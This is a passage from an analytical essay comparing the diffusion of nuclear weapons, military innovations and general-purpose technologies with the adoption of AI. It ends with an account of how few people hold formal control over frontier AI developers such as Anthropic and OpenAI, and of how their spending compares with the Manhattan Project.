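The dates reflect how much each government wanted a bomb as well as how hard it was to make one. Britain did not decide to build a bomb until 1947, and France waited until the mid-1950s. China was the last of these countries to build a fission bomb, but it built a fusion bomb only three years later, while France took eight years.

The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, points out that no later country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, which took about three and a half years. The later countries all knew that a bomb was possible, and most had help, but their speed depended on materials and industry. Groves had secretly bought up 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, which hampered the Soviets far more than any gap in their physics. His monopoly could not last, because uranium turned out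 to be fairly common once people looked for it.

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Technical difficulty cannot fully explain why there are so few, since Germany, Japan and several other rich countries could have built bombs and chose not to.

### A bomb designed from public sources

In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, one of the two American centres for designing nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists to design an atomic bomb without using secret information. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown country that would be next to get the bomb.

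David Dobson and David Pipkorn had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. According to records published by the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists could use open literature and the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid anything classified. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through facial expressions. Their bomb had to be powerful enough that having a few would affect a small nation's foreign relations. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three years and about three person-years of labor.

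The team chose a plutonium bomb over a simpler uranium one, partly because they found the problem more appealing. Two Livermore reviewers said this was logical for a scientist, but a government might care more about quick results. The design underwent a hypothetical test in April 1967. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, told the team that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

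Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the experiment shows how easy bombs are to design. Censors have blacked out most of the report. The surviving fragments of the official review show that Livermore's own calculations disagreed with the team's, and that the reviewers thought the team's confidence in the bomb's power unwarranted. Frank's remark comes from a participant's memory decades later, and "the same order of magnitude" could mean many things. Wellerstein guesses that the bomb, if it had worked at all, would have yielded a few kilotons at most, compared with about 13 for the Hiroshima bomb.

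In 2012 Wellerstein found no sign in the report that anyone except the designers expected the bomb to work. The newer records weaken that objection. Frank told official audiences that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department notice called the design workable, though neither gave supporting figures. The laboratory probably believed the bomb would explode, but how well is unknown.

Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done this, since the team belonged to the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They had also only designed a bomb, which was the cheapest part of the job. A small country that copied them would still have needed plutonium, and a separate estimate in the report put a plant to make it at about $60 million, with several hundred staff to run it.

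### Skill that documents do not convey

Frank told audiences that many people after the war had imagined a secret that would fit on a few sheets of paper. He said stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but real understanding was much harder to pass on. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi developed this idea in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and from skilled colleagues, not from documents. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes their definition of it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly".

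MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that weapons designers rely on judgement acquired over years of designing and testing. Equations and computer programs never fully describe an explosion, so designers have to decide which approximations to trust and whether a small change matters. A new nuclear state therefore has to reinvent part of the technology even if it has the plans. They concluded that if design work stopped and the last designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would to some extent have been uninvented.

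Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), writes that even at the height of the Cold War only about 50 Americans had this level of judgement, and that it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good designer. Under the working definition, these designers are one of the clearest examples of a small expert group in the history of weapons. But they depended on a vast industry and had no say over the use of their designs.

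Livermore's early history is good evidence for the argument. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests were humiliating failures. One did not knock over the tower that held the device. Dennis notes that Livermore was also trying out new designs and materials, so ambition contributed to the failures as well as inexperience.

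Britain had about twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, while the Soviet Union had the documents Fuchs had passed to it. If personal experience mattered most, Britain should have been quicker, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb three years earlier. Even counting from when each government committed fully to building a bomb, Britain took more than five years and the Soviet Union four. Experience surely helped the British, but Stalin's willingness to deprive the rest of the economy of resources mattered more.

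Dennis accepts most of the argument but gives it less weight. A lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme fail more often, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop a determined state. Know-how also becomes easier to obtain over time. In the 1930s hardly anyone could build a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, without help from a former student of its inventor, Lawrence, but companies now sell accelerators ready-made.

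Carrigan adds that states can acquire skill by sending people abroad. Five heads of South African nuclear laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, most of them in peaceful technology, before the country built its bombs. After 1991 Western governments worried that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their services to hostile states, but no mass emigration followed. Successful programmes have almost always used their own citizens. They learned from other countries' experts without hiring them, so watching only for departing scientists would miss most of the transfer of knowledge.

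### Aum Shinrikyo and the Khan network

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. It had thousands of followers, a lot of money and several trained scientists, and the police mostly left it alone. Its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody. It did make sarin, a nerve agent, and killed at least 20 people with it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But its factory for making far larger quantities never worked properly.

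Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), attribute part of the sect's failure with biological weapons to a lack of hands-on experience. The sect could buy equipment and read the literature, but its staff had little practice in the specific work they were attempting. Its leaders also valued loyalty over competence, changed plans often and worked in secrecy, so no outside expert could correct their mistakes. We can't tell from a single case which of these problems mattered most. The sect's chemical weapons killed people even though they fell far short of its aims, but nothing it made could have affected the balance of power.

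A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took the opposite approach and sold know-how that others had developed. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to URENCO, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges, and took the centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. From the late 1980s his network sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Libya got very little for its money. According to Dennis, Khan apparently promised it a complete system for producing weapons, but it was unclear who in Libya could have operated one. When Libya gave up its programme in 2003, much of the equipment was still in boxes. Iran had many more engineers, but still took nearly two decades to make the designs work. Carrigan describes one delay in which many Iranian centrifuges self-destructed, and the engineers had to discover by trial and error that the cause was how technicians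 handled the parts, because the documents had not warned them.

The same seller produced very different results in two countries, and the most obvious reason is the difference between the buyers' own engineers. Even Pakistan, which had Khan himself, seems to have gained less from foreign plans than expected. China reportedly gave it a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis thinks this hardly sped up Pakistan's bomb, because its engineers still had to learn how to build one. Khan did shorten the work for countries that could already do most of it, which is why Iran had an enrichment industry as early as it did.

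### Why complex weapons are harder to copy

The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli think imitation has become harder as weapons have become more complicated. Their article *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) contrasts two challengers, Germany and China. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made existing ones obsolete, and tried to keep its details secret. Germany had comparable ships in service by 1909, because its shipyards and steelworks could already do most of the work required. China had access to a globalised economy and stole large amounts of data about American stealth fighters, yet had great trouble matching the F-22, which entered service in 2005.

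On this account, the difference is the number of parts that have to work together. A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components, and one of the 2010s had about 300,000. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 used about a thousand lines of software, and the F-22 uses 1.7 million. A small flaw in one part can upset several others, and engineers find such flaws by building, testing and failing. What they learn is spread across thousands of employees in large organisations, so a spy who steals an engine's drawings still lacks the knowledge gained from years of failed engines.

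If the Gillis are right, a modern lead in weapons is secure because no small group has the knowledge needed to build them, so a rival could hire any ten engineers without getting much closer to catching up.

China looks like weaker evidence that know-how holds rivals back than it did in 2019. Its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, at first with Russian engines or improvised domestic ones, and by most outside estimates China has since built more of them than the United States built F-22s. The J-20 still came 12 years after the F-22, a delay four times as long as Germany's with battleships. But these are only two cases, and China started much further behind in aviation than Germany had in shipbuilding. A rival may also not need to match an aircraft if it can destroy the runways. And the difficulty of manufacturing a complex technology would not protect an AI model, because a thief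 could simply copy it.

### The costs of secrecy

Secrecy can cause mistakes and delays among colleagues and allies as well as enemies. The German army gave its scientists reports on uranium only when it thought they needed them, and Park and colleagues find that Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's work on the impurities in his graphite. British physicists also rejected graphite after a mistaken measurement, until the Americans corrected them. After the war, an American secrecy law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, cut Britain off from a project it had helped to start, and British scientists spent years recreating work that their colleagues had seen.

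Secret work also gets less criticism. In January 1941 Fermi and Bothe burned samples of graphite within two weeks of each other, and both found far less boron in the ash than there should have been. Szilard guessed correctly that much of the boron had escaped during the burning, but a physicist at National Carbon, which had measured the impurities in Fermi's graphite, dismissed the idea for much the same reason that Bothe had ruled out boron in Germany. In peacetime these physicists would probably have read one another's papers and settled the matter in months. Secrecy still prevents outsiders from checking the claim that the Nth Country Experiment succeeded.

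Secrecy made it harder for American officials to judge how long their own secret would last. In the autumn of 1945 Groves gave three estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, ranging from five to 20 years. Szilard said six years, and the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said five. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer, and therefore worse, estimates. Groves knew about the uranium monopoly and was right that industry would be the Soviets' main obstacle, but he underestimated how ruthlessly Stalin would overcome it. Many of the physicists knew their Soviet counterparts personally and rated them highly. Classification rules made it hard for anyone to put all this information together.

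Secrecy may have done its greatest harm to policy. When Roosevelt approved an expanded effort in October 1941, he reserved decisions about the bomb for a small political committee, and Bush told the scientists not to discuss or even consider policy. Ord calls this a large mistake, because the politicians had little time for the subject and the scientists did much of the best thinking about it. He suggests that the government could have asked the scientists for written advice without promising to follow it. In June 1945, officials did ask a panel of four scientists to find a harmless way of demonstrating the bomb to Japan, but the panel could not find one that it thought would work.

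In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt was receptive, but Churchill rejected the idea outright. The proposal might well have failed, since Stalin had little reason to trust governments that had hidden the project from him for years. But Churchill wanted to protect a secret that Soviet intelligence had been reading about since 1941.

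## Does inventing a technology matter more than adopting it widely?

Secrecy can keep a technology from rivals, but it does not make the inventor's own country use it well. For economic power, adopting a technology widely has usually mattered more than inventing it, and the same is often true of weapons. The atomic bomb is the main exception, and AI could become another if it can do the skilled work that adoption requires.

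### Two theories of how technology makes states strong

According to leading-sector theory, the older view, a state rises by dominating innovation in new, fast-growing industries. Its firms face little competition at first, so they earn large profits, which pay for more research and can support more military spending. Wellisz (2024) credits the historian Paul Kennedy with helping to popularise the theory. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review by the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes a strong version from the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who wrote that great powers had become dominant through a near-monopoly on such innovation. If the theory is right, a few inventors could matter a great deal, because they can found an industry.

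In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the technologies that matter most are general-purpose ones, such as electricity, which raise productivity in many industries. In his view, the country that spreads such a technology through its economy fastest gains the most, even if the idea came from abroad. That speed depends on what Ding calls skill infrastructure, the schools and training that produce large numbers of competent engineers. Examples include evening lectures at mechanics' institutes during the first industrial revolution and computer science degrees in the late twentieth century.

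A simple calculation shows how a late starter can win. Suppose country A starts using a technology *L* years before country B. Each year it spreads to a further *a* per cent of A's economy and *b* per cent of B's. B catches up *t* years after A's start, when

*a* × *t* = *b* × (*t* − *L*), or equivalently *t* = *b* × *L* ÷ (*b* − *a*).

If country A has a five-year lead in using a technology, but it spreads to another 2 per cent of A's economy each year and another 4 per cent of country B's, B catches up in year ten. By year 20 the technology has reached 60 per cent of B's economy and 40 per cent of A's. If it raises output by 30 per cent wherever people use it, B's total output has risen by 18 per cent and A's by 12 per cent.

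### Britain, the United States and Japan

Ding compares the theories across three industrial revolutions. *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable of reviews with a reply from Ding, discusses the cases.

| Period | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First industrial revolution, from the late 1700s | Britain rises through textiles and steam engines | Britain rises by mechanising many industries | Britain became the leading economy |
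| Second, from the late 1800s | Germany gains most, through chemicals and electrical goods | The United States gains most, through machine tools | The United States overtook Britain |
| Third, from the late 1900s | Japan overtakes the United States through consumer electronics and chips | The United States stays ahead by using computers more widely | The United States stayed ahead |

Both theories predict Britain's rise, so we can't use the outcome alone to choose between them. Ding's argument is based on how Britain rose. The country had many mechanics and engineers, and its trade associations connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, so machines spread well beyond the cotton mills.

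The second case is more useful because the theories conflict on it. Germany had the best chemists and most of the world's synthetic dye industry. American firms were better at spreading machine tools, which cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts for guns, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. The United States also applied basic chemical processes across more industries than Germany did, even though German scientists had made many of the discoveries. But the United States had other advantages, such as abundant land and coal and a huge domestic market, so it is hard to say how much of its rise was due to engineers.

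Japan is the clearest counterexample to leading-sector theory. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and made most of the world's memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to take the lead. But computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, particularly in services, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan's failure had little to do with technology. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so it would have needed twice the American GDP per person to have an economy as large. Its economy also grew by less than 1 per cent a year from 1990 to 2019, which he blames on a political unwillingness to carry out reforms.

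Ding replies that the challenge was real, because Japan's GDP per person peaked at around 85 per cent of the American level and its total GDP at 71 per cent. These figures can't come from the same measure, because Japan had half the population, so 85 per cent per person makes a total of only about 43 per cent. The 71 per cent probably uses the exchange rates of the mid-1990s, when the yen was extremely strong. Even 43 per cent would have made Japan a serious rival by historical standards, but it was so far from overtaking that Kang is right that Japan was never likely to have the larger economy. However, population doesn't explain why Japanese output per person stopped catching up, and Ding's theory is a plausible explanation.

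### Doubts about Ding's theory

Drezner accepts that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but he doubts that anyone can use Ding's theory to make predictions. General-purpose technologies are easy to recognise only after they have spread. Ding points to Sergio Petralia's method of counting how many classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. A technology that appears in many unrelated classes is probably general-purpose. This may help identify candidates, although a term can spread through patents faster than factories adopt the technology.

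The long delay between a technology's arrival and its economic gains is a harder problem. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity did not boom until the following decade. If the gains usually take this long, a shift in power begins decades before anyone can measure it, and few politicians plan that far ahead. Ding adds that the benefits of wide adoption are spread over so many people that nobody lobbies hard for them, whereas firms in a favoured industry know exactly what they stand to gain.

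Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to say in advance which kinds of school and training system will work. Otherwise a country's system looks good simply because the technology spread there. They also point out that governments sometimes block adoption on purpose, so a country can have all the engineers it needs and still not use a technology. Their example is the Trump administration's and Congress's efforts against renewable energy.

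### Why the inventors of the aircraft carrier fell behind

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, sets out a similar theory about armed forces in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Princeton University Press, 2010). His adoption-capacity theory holds that how a new way of fighting spreads, and who benefits, depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* explains that expensive innovations tend to reinforce the existing balance of power because rich states can afford them, while cheap ones threaten the most powerful states. Innovations that require a lot of reorganisation spread slowly, so the first state to master one keeps its lead for longer.

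Navies need both money and reorganisation to adopt aircraft carriers. Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was also the best at using battleships, and *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) argues that this held it back. Its admirals wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and came to treat the carrier as a floating airfield that could attack on its own. Britain also neglected carriers because the Royal Air Force ran the naval air arm until 1939 and had other priorities.

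The British did learn to attack with carriers. In November 1940, 21 aircraft from a single British carrier put three Italian battleships out of action at Taranto. But just over a year later, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers and about 350 aircraft. Japan had reorganised successfully but could not sustain a long war. American shipyards launched large carriers far faster than Japan could replace its losses, and the United States ended the war with the strongest carrier force in the world.

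Later navies found carriers just as hard to adopt. By Horowitz's account, the Soviet Union tried for decades and failed because crews have to launch and recover aircraft, run the ship and work with the rest of the fleet at the same time. By 2018, China had spent two decades trying to operate carriers and was only starting to become competent, though it has since commissioned a third, more advanced one. Most countries have not tried. They prefer to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

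An established power can also lose part of its advantage by inventing a new technology. When Britain's *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete, Germany had fewer of them to lose than Britain did, so in Horowitz's view the change eventually helped Germany gain on Britain.

Horowitz's theory has a problem much like the one Wei and Solingen found in Ding's. The Yale Review of International Studies complains that he never properly defines organisational capacity, which makes it easy to infer that a navy had it from the fact that it succeeded. Horowitz does use some independent signs of capacity, such as how much a force spends on experiments and how long ago its country last lost a major war or changed regime. The review's more persuasive criticism is that he neglects how badly states want a weapon. North Korea built a nuclear bomb despite being very poor, and South Korea gave up its programme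 after the United States extended nuclear protection to it.

### What small groups can still do

If Ding and Horowitz are right, inventors have less influence over the balance of power than the schools, firms and armed forces that adopt their ideas. In the mid-nineteenth century, every European power had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move and direct large forces quickly.

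Small groups can also affect adoption. Horowitz cites research by Stephen Rosen showing that armed forces take up new methods by promoting the officers who understand them. In 1926, for example, Congress required that aviators command American aircraft carriers, which gave pilots a route to the top of the navy. The people behind that rule may have done more for American carrier power than the British designers of the first carrier, even though they invented nothing. They could do this because they controlled an institution that a group of outside experts would have had to persuade.

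Invention also matters more when a rival has little time to catch up. In the earlier calculation, country A is ahead for the first ten years. If a war breaks out in year three, B's better schools will not help it much. Microwave radar reached British and American forces in time to affect the war. Germany might have used it equally well by 1950, but the war had ended by then.

### The bomb as an exception

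The atomic bomb changed relations between states without spreading through any economy. Nuclear power stations came later, but they supply only about a tenth of the world's electricity, and no country became a great power by building them. Ding can reasonably answer that his theory explains which economies pull ahead, and that the bomb did not decide this, but then his theory covers only part of the balance of power.

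Horowitz calls nuclear weapons "arguably an exception" to the rule that use matters more than the technology itself. In his terms, they cost a great deal but require little reorganisation. A navy needs years of practice to fight with carriers, while a state with a few crude bombs and a way to deliver them is already dangerous. Half an aircraft carrier is useless, but a poor state can spread the cost of a nuclear programme over decades and still end up with something its enemies have to take seriously.

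Horowitz writes in his book that nuclear weapons have traditionally widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. That fits the first two decades, when only the strongest states had them, but not the more recent cases of Pakistan and North Korea as well, since nuclear weapons protect both from much stronger enemies. His theory can explain the change because it predicts that more states will be able to build bombs as knowledge spreads and costs fall.

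The atomic bomb shows that a small group of inventors can matter even if their technology never spreads widely, provided that a few copies are enough to have a large effect. Few technologies meet that condition; electric motors, for example, did not affect any country's foreign policy when only a handful existed.

### Who is adopting AI?

Ding applies his theory to AI in the same book and concludes that the United States is better placed than China because it has more people with the relevant skills spread across its economy. He thinks American policymakers worry too much about advanced technology leaking to China, and that turning away Chinese students would shrink the US supply of AI engineers. In an interview with the *South China Morning Post*, reposted in climateerinvest's *China vs. USA* (2026), he predicts a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades.

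Other analysts make a similar forecast for the opposite reason. According to an article in the China Leadership Monitor, they expect China to fall short in AI, as Japan did in computing, because it cannot produce fundamental breakthroughs. The article counters that adoption matters more for AI than for most new technologies because AI could transform so many industries. If the United States stays ahead, that may not settle the argument, because the result would fit both views.

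Kang uses one of Ding's own figures to question his pessimism about China. Ding attributes 78 per cent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to total factor productivity, which means getting more output from the same labour and capital. A country that grew this way is presumably good at absorbing technology, although some of the improvement came from market reforms. China may also be following Ding's advice more closely than the United States is. In *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, Culbreth (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who says China is running "a different kind of race", in which it concentrates on adoption while American companies pursue breakthroughs.

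On the available figures, AI use is more common in the United States than in China, but China has more users because its population is much larger. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26.3 per cent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 per cent of working-age Chinese. This works out at about 58 million American users and 150 million Chinese users. The percentage is more relevant to Ding's theory, which is about productivity, while the total matters more for the overall size of an economy. Both figures are a year old, and CSIS reports that adoption was accelerating rapidly.

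We can also learn very little from these numbers about how people use AI. A student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay counts the same as an engineer who uses one to redesign a production line. Victor Seow, a historian in the roundtable, asks who decides what counts as successful adoption. The first factories to use electricity replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. A survey of which factories used electricity would have counted both arrangements the same.

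Pruet and colleagues suspect that much AI use is still at the first of these stages. They estimate that the United States has more than five million specialised AI chips, which could produce in a single day several times as much text as all the books ever written. Yet as of February 2026, this output had not changed the foundations of national power. They could not tell whether the models were too weak or people had not yet learned to use them. The national security experts they interviewed often called adoption the decisive factor for armed forces. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

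Horowitz expects armed forces to accept AI when it does not disrupt their structure and to resist it when it threatens senior careers. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone video, met relatively little resistance because it did not threaten any high-status job. But the US military declined to fund further development of the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. Horowitz warns that the United States could repeat the Royal Navy's mistake by inventing the technology and then using it less well than its rivals do.

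Countries without a leading AI company could gain as well. The economist Lee (2026) argues in *Diffusion not just innovation to determine AI impact* that the people who apply AI will determine its economic effect, so the rest of the world can play a part. Horowitz thought in 2018 that commercial AI would spread quickly between armed forces and give the first adopters only a short advantage. He added that if the necessary computing became too expensive for most countries, AI would instead widen the lead of rich countries.

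### Could AI carry out its own adoption?

These historical arguments all assume that people have to do the work of adoption. Wei and Solingen wonder whether AI is different, because it might replace workers so quickly that it drives its own spread. In Ding's account, the main obstacle to adoption is a shortage of engineers. If an AI model can do an engineer's job, a firm can run thousands of copies without waiting for universities to train more engineers. A model that rewrites a hospital's old software, connects it to new systems and teaches the staff to use it supplies the skills whose scarcity slowed the spread of electricity and computers.

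This seriously challenges Ding's theory and could greatly shorten the delay. Pruet and colleagues cite economic modelling by the research group Epoch AI in which AI doubles the world's productivity in three years. That result depends on the assumption that AI able to do most human work needs only 2,500 times as much training compute as the largest models so far, and nobody knows whether that is true. But even if the economy changed only a tenth as fast, a country would have little time to catch up by building better schools.

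Faster adoption would make a lead larger but shorter. If a technology spreads to another 2 per cent of each country's economy each year, a two-year lead puts the first country only 4 percentage points ahead. At 20 per cent a year the gap grows to 40 points, which could matter a great deal in a crisis. But the first country finishes adopting the technology in year five and the second in year seven. The gap is then gone, unless the leader has used its lead to gain something permanent.

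A shortage of skill is also only one of the obstacles to adoption. The Royal Navy had excellent engineers, but its admirals preferred battleships. An AI model could draft a plan to replace half of a navy's ships with drones but could not make the admirals accept it. In firms, managers resist changes that threaten their departments. Hospitals and banks have to satisfy regulators, and factories need new machines, which take time to build. AI will probably speed up adoption most in software and office work, where a lack of skilled labour is the main constraint, and least where someone with authority has a reason to refuse.

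If AI takes over much of the work of adopting new technologies, a country's supply of engineers will matter less than its access to capable models and the compute to run them. In Ding's theory, millions of trained people have power because nobody can replace them quickly. AI systems doing the same work would depend on whoever owns the models, and only a few companies own the best ones.

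## How few people control frontier AI, and whom do they depend on?

About a dozen people hold nearly all the formal power over Anthropic, a leading developer of frontier AI. The company has around 5,300 employees, and its models run on chips that many thousands of people at other companies design and make. Few people control each of its main rivals, too, and these companies rely on much the same suppliers.

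### Originators and builders

Small teams had some of the key ideas behind today's models. In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, a design that nearly all leading language models use. In 2020 ten researchers, most of them at OpenAI, showed that such models improve predictably as developers add compute and data, which gave companies a reason to spend billions on larger ones. Four of the ten later co-founded Anthropic.

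Building a leading model now takes far more people. Google's 2025 paper on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 authors. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* reports 770 staff at OpenAI and 300 at Anthropic, apparently as of late 2023. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026.

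| Developer | Staff | Who has the deciding votes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 5,300 (September 2026) | Seven co-founders, and a trust with five seats |
| OpenAI | About 4,500 (early 2026), with plans for 8,000 | The 11 directors of the OpenAI Foundation |
| Google DeepMind | Around 6,000 (2025) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through their shares in Google's parent company |
| DeepSeek | Under 200 (early 2025) | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng |

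Only Anthropic's staff figure comes from a securities filing. The others are press estimates, and DeepSeek's is almost two years old.

All these totals include staff such as salespeople and lawyers, who don't shape the models. In May 2025 Reuters reported that industry estimates of the number of researchers who could determine whether a company succeeds or fails ranged from a few dozen to about a thousand. Nobody has defined this group carefully, and recruiters have an interest in making it sound small. But companies have offered some researchers pay packages worth over $100 million, which they would be unlikely to do if those researchers were easy to replace. Even the top estimate, which covers the whole industry, is only about 6 per cent of the roughly 16,000 people in the table.

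DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the best evidence that a small company can get close to the frontier, but it depends on chips it cannot make. Its December 2024 paper on the V3 model names about 200 people, most of them in research or engineering. They could start from methods that larger companies had published, and they had thousands of Nvidia chips from the hedge fund of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Liang said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China.

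### Who has the votes

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 but gave the buyers little say. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Neither share entitles its holder to any profits. In the filing, Anthropic warns ordinary shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

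*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share of the vote follows the split among public shareholders. They lose that share once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust has four members and an empty seat. Its members include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, neither of whom helped invent or build the technology.

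Four of the seven founders make a majority. If the trust also decides by majority, three trustees would be enough even with all five seats filled. Seven people, four founders and three trustees, could therefore choose the whole board and win almost any shareholder vote if they agreed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust in a disagreement if the employees side with them. Employees have a special class of stock that can be voted on only a few matters. On this reading, the trust is weakest while the founders remain, and would run the company only after enough of them had left.

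Control over frontier AI has little to do with ownership. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, owned only about 2 per cent of the company in August (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*). Amazon and Google own Anthropic stock that carries no votes.

OpenAI also separates ownership from control. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft owns 27 per cent, but only the Foundation appoints the board. The Foundation would keep this power even if it sold its whole stake, because it comes with a special share, as *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) points out.

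The OpenAI Foundation is meant to put its charitable mission ahead of profit, but nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company's first year under its new structure. This makes the Foundation's task difficult, because those nine would have to overrule their own decisions. Even fewer people hold day-to-day power. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a report that Sam Altman remains chief executive while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, runs most of its operations.

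People with formal control of a company may also be unable to enforce their decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do. Microsoft offered jobs to the whole staff, and more than 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the votes, but most of the company's value depended on staff who could leave, and Microsoft had the money and computers to employ them. Counting only the people with legal control would have left out both the staff and Microsoft.

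### The cost compared with the atomic bomb

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on staff, according to EconoTimes. Like the Manhattan Project, it spends much more on equipment than on experts, although the experts' share is larger than the 8 per cent that the project spent on scientific work on the bomb.

At its peak in 1944, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP. American GDP is now about $32 trillion, so the same share would be

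0.004 × $32 trillion = $128 billion a year.

Anthropic's spending on compute, at the rate of early 2026, comes to $17.9 billion a year, or about 0.06 per cent of GDP. That is a seventh of the Manhattan Project's share. The industry as a whole spends far more. At the start of 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it on data centres and the equipment inside them:

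$650 billion ÷ $32 trillion ≈ 2 per cent, or five times 0.4 per cent.

This comparison overstates American spending on AI, because some of the money goes on ordinary cloud computing, warehouses or sites abroad. If only half of it counted, the share would still be 1 per cent, more than twice the Manhattan Project's. But AI spending is divided among competitors who duplicate much of one another's work, whereas the Manhattan Project was a single project under one general. The industry's total is therefore a poor guide to the resources any one small group can command.

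Private investors now provide sums that only a government at war could once spend on a new technology. Anthropic (2026) reports that its share sale raised about $119.5 billion, which is 0.37 per cent of a year's GDP. Seven companies, including Nvidia, TSMC, Google and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of that in non-voting shares. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reports that the company raised $110 billion in February from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

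Several of these investors are also suppliers, so part of the money returns to them as payment for chips and data centres. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) calls this "circular financing" and warns that people who own no AI stocks would also suffer in a downturn.

Even these sums do not cover what Anthropic has promised to spend. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts its computing commitments at $637 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. The company had more than $130 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June. With the roughly $118 billion from the share sale, that makes about $250 billion, or two-fifths of the lower figure.

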